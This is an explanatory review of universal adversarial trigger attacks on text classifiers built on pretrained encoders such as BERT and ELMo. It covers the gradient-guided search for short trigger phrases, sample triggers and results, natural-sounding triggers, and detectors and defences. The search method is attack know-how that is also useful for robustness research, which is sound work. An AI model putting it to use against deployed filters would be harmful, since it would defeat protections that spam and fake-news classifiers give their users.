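# Universal trigger attacks on defended text classifiers built on pretrained encoders

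## Text classifiers built on pretrained encoders and how attacks on them are scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable or flag news articles as probable fakes. Many current classifiers are built on a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of unlabelled text to turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a classifier can use.

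An attacker can often find a short phrase, typically two or three words of apparent nonsense, that makes a text classifier built on a pretrained encoder misclassify most texts containing it. Researchers call this phrase a universal trigger, or trigger for short. Defenders have responded with special training and with detectors, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy these measures preserve.

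### From a review to a probability

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) gives the film review "this movie is awesome" as an example. A classifier built on BERT, the Google encoder described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), might have to label this review positive or negative.

The program first splits the review into tokens, the units the network handles. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. The program also adds a special marker before the text and another after it, so the review becomes six tokens. The model then represents each token by a vector called an embedding. In the base version of BERT, an embedding holds 768 numbers and is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the text it belongs to. Some tasks use pairs of texts,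 but with a single review the third vector is the same for every token.

The six vectors pass through twelve encoder layers. Each layer recalculates every vector from all the others, on both sides, so "awesome" after "is" ends up with a different vector from "awesome" after "hardly". The output layer uses only the opening marker's final vector, which it multiplies by a small table of weights to get one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the scores were 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the powers would be about 7.39 and 0.37, giving probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and the classifier would output "positive".

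Every token in the input can change the opening marker's vector, and therefore the classifier's prediction. If an attacker puts three words in front of a review, the encoder's twelve layers process them in the same way as the reviewer's own words.

The weights in those layers are trained in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. For pretraining, Devlin and colleagues used 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and adjusted the weights so that the network predicted the original tokens from the words on both sides. They also trained the network to predict whether one passage actually followed another. Neither task required human labelling. For fine-tuning, an engineer adds an output layer and trains the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. With two classes, the new layer has only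 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million already set by pretraining, and fine-tuning takes one to a few hours on suitable hardware.

Pretraining exposes a network to far more English than a standard collection of film reviews, which contains perhaps 230,000 words in all. This might make a classifier harder to attack, but neither pretraining task involves an adversary, and seeing more ordinary text need not help against phrases that no ordinary writer would produce.

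Studies of triggers usually compare BERT with two older designs, and the models used by Le and colleagues are typical. Their convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over two, three or four neighbouring words at a time and keeps the strongest responses. It has about 6 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Their recurrent network (RNN) processes the text word by word, updating a running summary, and has 6.1 million parameters. Their BERT has 109 million. Both older networks start from GloVe, a published table that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers. These vectors are static, so "awesome" has the same one in every sentence, and only the small network on top can take neighbouring words into account.

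GloVe vectors are also learned from large bodies of unlabelled text, though. The comparison is therefore between a small network that uses pretrained vectors for single words and a network eighteen times its size that was pretrained on whole passages. If BERT withstands an attack better than a CNN, pretraining is only one possible explanation.

### Changing a text and adding to it

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "evasion attack" to mean modifying an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and calls the modified input an "adversarial example". Evasion attacks on text classifiers come in two main kinds.

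A substitution attack changes words or characters in a single text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented a standard example, a program called TextFooler. In one case, a critic complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which reversed a recurrent classifier's prediction. To find these changes, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then tries near-synonyms for the words that matter most until the prediction changes.

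This attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It requires many queries because the attacker must start over with each text. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries to BERT per review, so disguising a thousand reviews would take about 166,000 queries.

A universal trigger is a sequence of tokens added to every text, leaving the original wording unchanged. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2017 that adding a single faint pattern could fool a classifier on most images (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied it to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Adding one of their triggers, "zoning tapping fiennes", to the start of positive film reviews lowered a recurrent classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2%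 to 29.1%. The altered reviews look odd, but a human reader would still recognise the praise.

The step that takes the most computation, a guided search through the vocabulary, happens once. After that, the attack consists of pasting three words into a text. The person pasting them doesn't need access to the classifier or any understanding of it, and may well have got the phrase from someone else. Wallace and colleagues give this as the main reason to worry about triggers. But the same phrase appears in every attacked text, so a defender can look for it.

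How much the attacker must know about the model depends on the stage of the attack. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and therefore its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as each number in the input changes. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit texts and see the labels or confidence scores that come back. TextFooler needs only black-box access, but it needs that access for every text it attacks. Wallace and colleagues' search needs white-box access to some model, but using the trigger afterwards needs none.

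An attacker may search for a trigger on a model other than the target, either by training a classifier on similar data or by querying the target and imitating it, and then try the trigger on the target. Success against a model other than the one the attack was prepared for is known as transfer, and it varies a great deal. Jin and colleagues collected altered film reviews that a CNN always misclassified, but BERT still classified 90.2% of them correctly. Wallace and colleagues used two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another to find the trigger "nobody". On sentence pairs where the second does follow, adding that word reduced the accuracy of a third model, which was not used in the search, from 90.9% to 0.5%. Because the tasks and models differ, these results do not show which kind of attack transfers better.

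### Four collections of test texts

Le and colleagues used four public datasets in their experiments. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same four to test a newer trigger attack against defended classifiers. The sizes below are the rounded figures Le and colleagues give. The chance level is the expected score from random guessing if the classes were equal in size.

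| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Classes | Texts | Average words | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative opinion of a film | 2 | 11,000 | 21 | 50% |
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Positive or negative opinion of a film | 2 | 101,000 | 19 | 50% |
| Subjectivity | Opinion or factual statement | 2 | 10,000 | 24 | 50% |
| AG News | World, sports, business, or science and technology | 4 | 120,000 | 38 | 25% |

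Peng and colleagues use 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for the attacker's search and 10% for the final test, so triggers are tested on texts that were not used to find them. The test sets for Movie Reviews and Subjectivity have only about 1,100 and 1,000 texts. An accuracy near 50% therefore has a margin of sampling error of roughly ±3 percentage points on these datasets, compared with about ±1 on AG News. A two-point gap between defences on the two smaller datasets is thus weak evidence of a real difference.

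### Reading the scores

The basic score is accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. It should be compared with the accuracy on the unaltered texts. For a BERT classifier with one form of defensive training, Peng and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy on AG News before the attack and 58.5% after it.

The plain difference in accuracy is 34.0 percentage points. The relative loss is that difference as a share of the original accuracy, 34.0 / 92.5, or 36.8%. Equivalently, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 41.5%, more than fivefold. These figures all describe the same change, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. Peng and colleagues, for example, write "34.0%" in their abstract for a drop that their table shows is 34.0 percentage points.

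An accuracy score has to be judged against chance. An accuracy of 58.5% is well above chance on AG News, where guessing scores 25%, but would be little better than chance on Movie Reviews, where guessing scores 50%. On AG News, the attack cut the defended classifier's margin over chance by about half, from 67.5 to 33.5 percentage points.

Less obviously, the measured effect of an attack also depends on which texts the researchers average over. Many triggers push every answer towards one class. For example, a classifier might correctly label 86% of 500 positive reviews and 86% of 500 negative ones. A trigger that pushes towards "negative" might cut accuracy on the positive reviews to 29% but raise it on the negative ones to 97%. Accuracy over the whole test set would then be 63%, so the same trigger would cause a loss of 57 points on the attacked class and 23 points overall.

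If a trigger made the classifier label every review negative, accuracy on a whole test set with two equal classes would be 50%, because every negative review would be classified correctly. With four equal classes, the floor is 25%. A score far below the floor must have been obtained differently, perhaps by measuring only the attacked class or by using a separate trigger for each class. Wallace and colleagues report accuracy on one class at a time. Le and colleagues do the same, so their figures of 1.7% and 0.4% for a CNN under two-word triggers on Movie Reviews are not comparable with whole-set accuracy.

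Some papers, especially those on images, instead use the fooling ratio, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under attack. It counts a change from a wrong label to a right one as a success for the attacker, so it can exceed the fall in accuracy.

Defences that try to detect attacked texts and hold them back before anyone relies on the classifier's answer need their own scores. The true positive rate is the share of attacked texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% receives 10 attacked texts and 1,000 harmless ones, it catches 9 attacks and raises 50 false alarms.

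Most detectors give each text a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The AUC (area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at all thresholds) summarizes this trade-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two attacked texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the attacked text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

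Detectors can also worsen the performance of the classifier they protect, so Le and colleagues measure the F1 score on unattacked texts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of texts deserving a label that get it). On balanced datasets, it is usually close to accuracy.

A detector can have a high true positive rate and still be useless. Peng and colleagues ran DARCY, a trigger detector designed by Le and colleagues, on film reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead BERT. DARCY flagged 99.4% of the altered reviews but also 99.4% of the harmless ones, and its AUC was 50.0%.

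## How one short phrase is found that misleads a classifier on most inputs

Wallace and colleagues use the classifier's gradients to discard almost all candidate phrases without testing them. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, and an attacker who tried them all to find the most harmful one would have to test each on hundreds of texts.

### The objective

The attacker first chooses a wrong answer, called the target label. To attack positive film reviews, for example, the attacker gathers positive reviews and makes "negative" the target. A loss function then measures how far the classifier is from giving that answer. Wallace and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target label. The loss is about 3.0 when that probability is 5% and about 0.05 when it is 95%.

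The best trigger is the one with the lowest average loss over the whole dataset:

minimise over *t* the average of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*)) across all texts *x*

Here *t* is the trigger, *x* is the text with the trigger in front of it, *f* is the classifier, *ỹ* is the target label and *L* is the loss.

A phrase that misleads the classifier on only one review scores poorly on this measure, whereas a substitution attack such as TextFooler only has to reverse the prediction for a single text. The loss also guides the search better than accuracy does. If a new word raises the probability of "negative" from 5% to 40%, the classifier still predicts "positive" and its accuracy stays the same. But the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.9, so the attacker can tell that the word is worth keeping.

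### Choosing the next word

The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the" and replaces its words one at a time. An attacker can shift each pixel of an image slightly in whichever direction increases the error. Words can't be shifted this way, because a point halfway between the embeddings of "the" and "tapping" is not the embedding of any word. Wallace and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *HotFlip* (2017), a paper on fooling classifiers by changing single characters. The method uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible swap. Calculating the effects exactly would require running the classifier once for each swap, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

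The gradient here has one entry for each number in the trigger word's embedding. If the loss followed a straight line, replacing the current embedding *e* with a new one *e′* would change the loss by

(*e′* − *e*) · *g*

where *g* is the gradient and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current word's embedding is (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient is (0.8, −0.4). Three candidate words would then score as follows.

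| Candidate's embedding | Candidate minus current word | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.3) | (−1.0, 0.1) | 0.8 × (−1.0) + (−0.4) × 0.1 | −0.84 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.8 × 0.4 + (−0.4) × 0.7 | 0.04 |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.8 × (−0.3) + (−0.4) × 0.4 | −0.40 |

The attacker wants the lowest loss, so they choose the first candidate. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and real vocabularies have thousands of words, but the procedure is the same. The attacker runs one backward pass through the network to get the gradient, then computes one dot product per word.

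The straight-line estimate is reliable only close to the current embedding, and most words' embeddings are far from it. A candidate with an estimated change of −0.84 might lower the loss by only 0.1, or raise it. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the estimate only to choose a shortlist, which has 20 words for film reviews. They run the classifier with each shortlisted word in place, keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss, and move on to the next position. They repeat this process on new batches of texts until the trigger stops changing. Testing a longer shortlist greatly improved their results.

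The method can also keep several unfinished triggers at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam of five, the attacker tests 20 words in the first position and keeps the best five, then tests 20 continuations of each, 100 in all, and again keeps the best five. This guards against choosing a first word that works poorly with any second word. But Wallace and colleagues saw little or no benefit for text classifiers, and they used a beam of one for their word-level triggers. Starting the search from different random points also made little difference to the final loss. They take this as a sign that many effective triggers exist, in which case blocking one known phrase does not remove the weakness.

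### Results on classifiers without a pretrained encoder

Wallace and colleagues' main sentiment classifier was a recurrent network with static word vectors. They searched for triggers on one part of the SST film reviews and measured their effect on another. Before searching, they removed the words on a published sentiment list from the vocabulary, since otherwise the search could return "amazing" as a trigger for negative reviews.

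A one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%. The three words "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. Going from three words to ten lowered accuracy by only 16 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first word, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice has little reason to use a long trigger. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

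Wallace and colleagues' other test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise that describes a photograph and a hypothesis. The classifier must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). They put one word in front of the hypothesis, and searched for that word using the averaged gradients of two networks that used static GloVe vectors. They also tried the words on a network built with ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. The figures below are for one of the two GloVe networks.

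| Correct label | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with the most damaging word | Average loss over five trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 0.03% ("nobody") | 88.7 points |
| Neutral | 84.6% | 0.5% ("nobody") | 80.9 points |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 73.3% ("joyously") | 8.0 points |

The other GloVe network lost 89.0, 63.7 and 18.2 points on average.

The near-zero scores on SNLI are weaker evidence of the search's value than the film-review results. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried an attack without gradients, drawing 256 random word sequences and keeping the most damaging one. Three random words cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to 0.4%. On positive SST reviews, the best three random words cut accuracy from 89.0% to 49.2%, while Wallace and colleagues' search cut it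 to 18.9% on the same classifier. The guided search therefore matters a great deal for sentiment but hardly at all for entailment, where almost any suitable word works.

### Why one phrase works on many texts

Part of the explanation is that the gradient used to rank the candidates is a mean over a batch of texts. The toy gradient of (0.8, −0.4) could be the mean of (0.9, −0.5) for one review and (0.7, −0.3) for another, in which case much the same words would do harm in both. If the two gradients were (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), the mean would be zero and the search would have no direction to follow. A strong universal trigger can exist only if the classifier reacts to certain words in much the same way whatever text follows them. Similarly, in the image research that Zhang and colleagues survey, a universal pattern dominates the network's prediction, and the image underneath behaves almost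 like noise.

A classifier can acquire such fixed reactions from its labelled training data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined how this happens in SNLI. Paid workers read each premise, a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Many took the same shortcuts. For contradictions, they often negated the premise or described someone as sleeping. For entailments, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged these replacements, since the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." For neutral hypotheses, workers added a purpose or a detail that the photograph couldn't confirm.

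Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. To measure their strength, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not judge whether one sentence followed from another, yet it labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

The link between a particular word and a label has a standard measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

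PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of the ratio of the label's share among texts containing the word to its share among all texts. PMI is zero if the two shares are equal. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses containing "nobody is", all labeled "contradiction". Contradictions make up about a third of the dataset, so the PMI is log(1 / 0.333), or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. Rare words can reach the same value by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. With this adjustment, a word that occurred three times, always in contradictions, would have counts of 103, 100 and 100 and a PMI close to zero.

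Wallace and colleagues compared their triggers with this PMI ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and all ten contradiction triggers they list were above the 97th percentile. They then used words from the top of the ranking as triggers, without any search. Putting "no" in front of entailed hypotheses cut one network's accuracy on them to 2.3%, and "tv" cut it to 1.5%. The match was weaker for triggers meant to produce "entailment". Five of those ten words fell below the 90th percentile, but these triggers also mostly failed.

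Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, searched for triggers without using real texts. They generated artificial texts that the classifier assigned to one class with high confidence, then ran the usual search on those. Searches for a trigger that turns neutral pairs into contradictions found the word "spacecraft" with real data, with artificial pairs, and with artificial hypotheses that had no premise. The word cut one network's accuracy from 88% to 12%. Since the same word turned up without any training text, the shortcut must be present in the network's weights.

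This is relevant to pretrained encoders because fine-tuning uses the same labelled examples whatever the encoder learned beforehand. Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained encoder, on SNLI hypotheses alone and reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when the premise was included. Pretraining did not stop the network from learning the artefacts when it had nothing else to learn from.

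Artefacts are not a complete explanation, however. When Wallace and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph, words with high PMI made poor triggers. They offer no PMI analysis for film reviews. "Comedy" is one of the most common words in positive SST reviews, which may help explain "comedy comedy blutarsky", but there is no obvious similar explanation for "zoning tapping fiennes".

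The contradiction class may resist triggers because, as Wallace and colleagues suspect, the networks lean towards "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The data would encourage this bias, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger cannot overlap with thousands of different premises, so it cannot exploit the bias.

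That would explain the failure to turn contradictions into entailments, but an attacker could also aim for "neutral". In one of the GloVe networks, "championship" moved 98.4% of entailment pairs to "neutral", while none of the five best words against contradictions moved more than 36.0% of those pairs to that label. Part of the reason may be that an added word changes the correct label more often for entailments than for contradictions. If a photograph shows a man outdoors, "a man is outdoors" must be true but "a sad man is outdoors" might not be, so adding "sad" makes "neutral" a defensible answer. Adding a detail to a false sentence usually leaves it false. Some of the apparent robustness on contradictions, and some of the apparent failure on entailments, may therefore be correct behaviour.

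Singla and colleagues suggest instead that a class with fewer artefacts is harder to attack. This fits SNLI poorly, because negation gives contradiction some of the clearest artefacts in the dataset. Contradiction is also hard to attack only when the trigger is short. When Song and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' search to find a five-word trigger, it returned "mammals tall beings interact near", which cut accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 13.4%. Most of these words are general ones of the kind that workers used to write entailments.

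### Triggers that change the correct answer

Measuring accuracy under attack assumes that the trigger leaves the original label correct. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, showed how much this assumption can matter. They attacked a fact-checking classifier, built on the pretrained encoder RoBERTa, that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. To turn "supports" into "refutes", the ordinary search put words such as "nothing" and "nobody" in front of claims. The evidence may really refute a claim that starts with "none", in which case the classifier's new answer is correct.

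The team then added a second term to the objective, so that the search had to mislead the fact-checker while keeping each claim close to its original meaning, as scored by another network. Negation words made up 8 of the 18 leading triggers under the original objective but only 1 of 18 under the new one. For supported claims attacked towards "refutes", triggers found with the original objective cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.938 to 0.060, while those found with the new one cut it only to 0.702.

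The damage fell by about three-quarters once the trigger had to preserve the meaning. This probably overstates the share caused by triggers that changed the correct label, because the extra condition makes the search harder and may also rule out some triggers that mislead the classifier without changing the label. Real errors remained. The team used a language model to write complete claims around the meaning-preserving trigger words, and annotators checked the claims. The classifier's F1 score was 0.635 on these 156 claims, compared with 0.866 on ordinary claims.

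Atanasova and colleagues raise the same objection to the SNLI triggers. The objection is strong for "nobody", the most damaging word in that experiment, but weaker for "tv", which is not a negation word but still makes the classifier predict contradiction for almost every input.

### Triggers that read like ordinary English

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. Song and colleagues calculated that its words occur an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of normal reviews. They set out to find less suspicious-looking triggers.

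Song and colleagues searched through the inputs of a text generator instead of through a vocabulary. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. Those numbers, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow the classifier's gradient step by step towards a more harmful phrase. They kept each list within a fixed distance of its starting point, since the generator tends to produce gibberish from unusual inputs. They ran the process from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by a score that combined how much each phrase reduced accuracy with how predictable its wording was to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. For film reviews this took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

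The table gives accuracy for the natural-sounding triggers and, on the same classifiers, for Wallace and colleagues' search.

| Texts under attack | No trigger | Natural, 3 words | Wallace and colleagues, 3 words | Natural, 8 words | Wallace and colleagues, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0% | 43.0% | 18.9% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| SST, negative | 82.6% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
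| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 54.6% | 47.2% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The phrase "combined energy efficiency" produced the 20.0% on negative reviews. Natural wording weakens the attack, particularly on positive reviews, where the three-word trigger "but neither the" did only slightly better than the best of 256 random word sequences. This loss may be avoidable, though, because among the 256 candidates for one of the eight-word attacks, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between how predictable a phrase was and how much harm it did.

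The natural triggers were harder to detect automatically than the older ones. Their word frequencies and their predictability to GPT-2 were much closer to those of real text, and on SNLI they were more predictable than the real hypotheses. Grammar checkers separated the two kinds of trigger less clearly. One reported errors in 12.5% of the words in the natural triggers and 15.6% of the words in the older ones.

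Song and colleagues also paid online workers to judge the texts. When shown two triggers side by side, workers picked the new kind as more natural in 77.8% of answers. When shown a single text, they called it natural 44.3% of the time if it contained a new trigger, 22.8% if it contained one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers, and 83.1% if it was real. Human readers would therefore still find something wrong with about half of the texts containing the new triggers.

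The workers judged whether each text looked natural, not which label it deserved. Some of the SNLI triggers, such as "there is no" and "the man drowned in hospital and died in", probably change the correct label.

In the later study *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more damage with phrases that also look grammatical. They modified Wallace and colleagues' search so that the trigger had to follow a common sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and be reasonably predictable under GPT-2. These triggers cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive SST reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. The researchers also retrained the classifier on triggers.

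One of Arockiaraj and colleagues' triggers against positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words to prevent such triggers, but Arockiaraj and colleagues describe no such filter. The comparison attacks in their paper indicate how much filtering matters.

| Source of the phrase | Phrase | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 0.91 |
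| Choice by hand | bad bad bad | 0.38 |
| Best of a random sample | pointless sooooo lifeless | 0.11 |
| Wallace and colleagues' search, run again | sucks lifeless lifeless | 0.09 |
| New method | irredeemably disgusting garbage | 0.04 |

Writing "bad" three times, without any search, produces about three-fifths of the total fall. The rerun of the older search reached 0.09, far below the 0.29 that Wallace and colleagues published for the same dataset and trigger length. The sentiment words most likely explain the gap. The new method reached 0.12, slightly worse for the attacker than the rerun's 0.09.

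A person who read "irredeemably disgusting garbage" followed by warm praise might call the review negative, mixed or sarcastic. Arockiaraj and colleagues do not report testing how people would label the altered reviews. If readers judged half of them to be negative, a classifier that called 96% of them negative would be right between 46% and 54% of the time, rather than 4%. The paper shows that strongly worded abuse can outweigh the rest of a review, but its figures are not comparable with results for neutral triggers.

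Removing a list of sentiment words reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Singla and colleagues used such a list, yet their trigger, which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, was "useless endurance useless". Song and colleagues also used one, but when they ran the older search, it still returned "vividly riveting soar" as a trigger against negative reviews. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is better evidence of a fault in the classifier, since no reader would take those words as an opinion about a film.

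## How much protection pretraining gives by itself

The classifiers in most of those experiments were small networks with static word vectors. A pretrained encoder might withstand the same attacks better, even without an added defence, but there are also reasonable arguments that it would withstand them less well.

### Reasons to expect protection, and reasons not to

Universal triggers exploit a classifier's fixed reactions to particular words. Static word vectors encourage such reactions, but a pretrained encoder's vectors depend on context, so the same trigger could have a different effect in front of each text. Pretraining could also make the classifier rely less on single words that happen to correlate with one label in the training data.

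Pretrained networks also tend to lose less accuracy on texts unlike those used for fine-tuning, such as restaurant reviews after training on film reviews. But unlike a change of subject, a trigger search targets the classifier's weak points. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites several image-recognition studies in which more unlabelled pretraining data or a larger network increased resistance to attack, although later work on images concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

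The main argument against relying on pretraining for protection is that many classifiers start from the same weights. Engineers often build on one of a few public encoders, which an attacker can also download. This gives the attacker white-box access to the starting point of classifiers they have never seen. If fine-tuning leaves the encoder's responses to inputs mostly intact, one trigger could work on all the classifiers built from it. A CNN trained from scratch has no public starting weights for an attacker to study.

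A weakness in the pretrained weights will spread to classifiers built on them. If the weakness comes instead from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning, as annotation artefacts do, an attacker needs similar examples to exploit it.

### Early tests with ELMo

Wallace and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier built on ELMo, which computes a word's vector from its characters and its context. Because ELMo reads characters, an attacker can use strings that are not words. Adding "u^{b" to the front of each positive review reduced the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. Adding "m&s~" to negative reviews reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 52.2%.

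These losses of about 38 percentage points are close to the 40 points that the classifier with static vectors lost to a single word. The comparison puts ELMo at a slight disadvantage, because its attacker could combine characters freely while the other attacker had to choose from a list of words. However, a simple filter would catch "u^{b" much more easily than a real word.

The second test used one-word SNLI triggers against an ELMo network. Wallace and colleagues had found these triggers using two GloVe networks, without using the ELMo network. One of the GloVe networks had the same design as the ELMo network, so the two differ mainly in their embeddings. The losses below are averages over five trigger words.

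| Correct label | GloVe: accuracy before attack | GloVe: average loss | ELMo: accuracy before attack | ELMo: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 89.0 points | 90.9% | 90.3 points |
| Neutral | 79.7% | 63.7 points | 83.0% | 64.1 points |
| Contradiction | 84.8% | 18.2 points | 85.2% | 19.4 points |

Pretraining gave no measurable protection in this test. The ELMo network lost slightly more accuracy on every label, including 90.25 points on entailment, even though it started with higher accuracy and the attackers never used its gradients.

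However, this is weak evidence for the argument about shared weights, because ELMo and GloVe share no weights. All the networks learned from the same SNLI examples, and annotation artefacts in those examples are a more likely reason for the transfer. Random words also do almost as much damage as triggers on entailment pairs, so a trigger's transfer between SNLI networks need not be due to the search that found it.

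Transfer was much less regular when Wallace and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph. They counted an attack as successful if the system gave exactly the attacker's chosen answer. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on the GloVe system used to find the triggers and 49.7% on an ELMo system. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the GloVe system but only 4.2% on the ELMo system.

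### Separating the embeddings from the network above them

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, compared embeddings and network designs more systematically. They trained recurrent networks, CNNs and networks with a single layer of self-attention, the operation BERT uses to recalculate each vector from all the others. Each design either learned its word vectors from scratch or took them from GloVe, FastText (another published table of static vectors) or BERT's last layer. The researchers froze all the pretrained vectors, so training changed only the small network on top of them.

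They attacked each classifier with Wallace and colleagues' search and with two "data-free" versions of their own, which need only one text. In both versions, the attacker converts the text and the unfinished trigger into vectors and makes ten altered copies. One version adds a little random noise to each copy, and the other scales the vectors down towards zero in equal steps. The attacker then uses the average gradient over the copies instead of the average over a batch of real texts. The attacker can write the one text by hand, as long as it doesn't belong to the target class.

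Every trigger was three words long and contained no sentiment words. The target class was "negative" for SST film reviews and Yelp business reviews, and "business" for AG News. The table gives the share of texts from other classes that the most successful of the three attacks moved into the target class.

| Dataset | Network | Learned from scratch | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
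| SST | Recurrent | 53% | 44% | 85% | 43% |
| SST | CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| SST | Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp | Recurrent | 100% | 89% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp | CNN | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
| AG News | Recurrent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| AG News | CNN | 100% | 91% | 100% | 6% |
| AG News | Self-attention | 2% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

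Among the networks that learned their vectors from scratch, self-attention was the most robust design on every dataset. Static pretrained vectors removed that advantage on both review datasets. With GloVe, the attack success rate against the self-attention network rose from 43% to 100% on SST and from 15% to 97% on Yelp. The pattern is less clear on AG News, where FastText reduced robustness but GloVe did not.

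Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention prevents shortcuts because it represents each word in the context of all the others. To test this, they took the five SST words most closely tied to a label and used each one as a trigger. The words misled the recurrent network on 10% to 20% of texts and the CNN on 10% to 50%, but never misled the self-attention network. However, a self-attention network of the same design failed completely with GloVe vectors, so representing words in context is not enough protection by itself.

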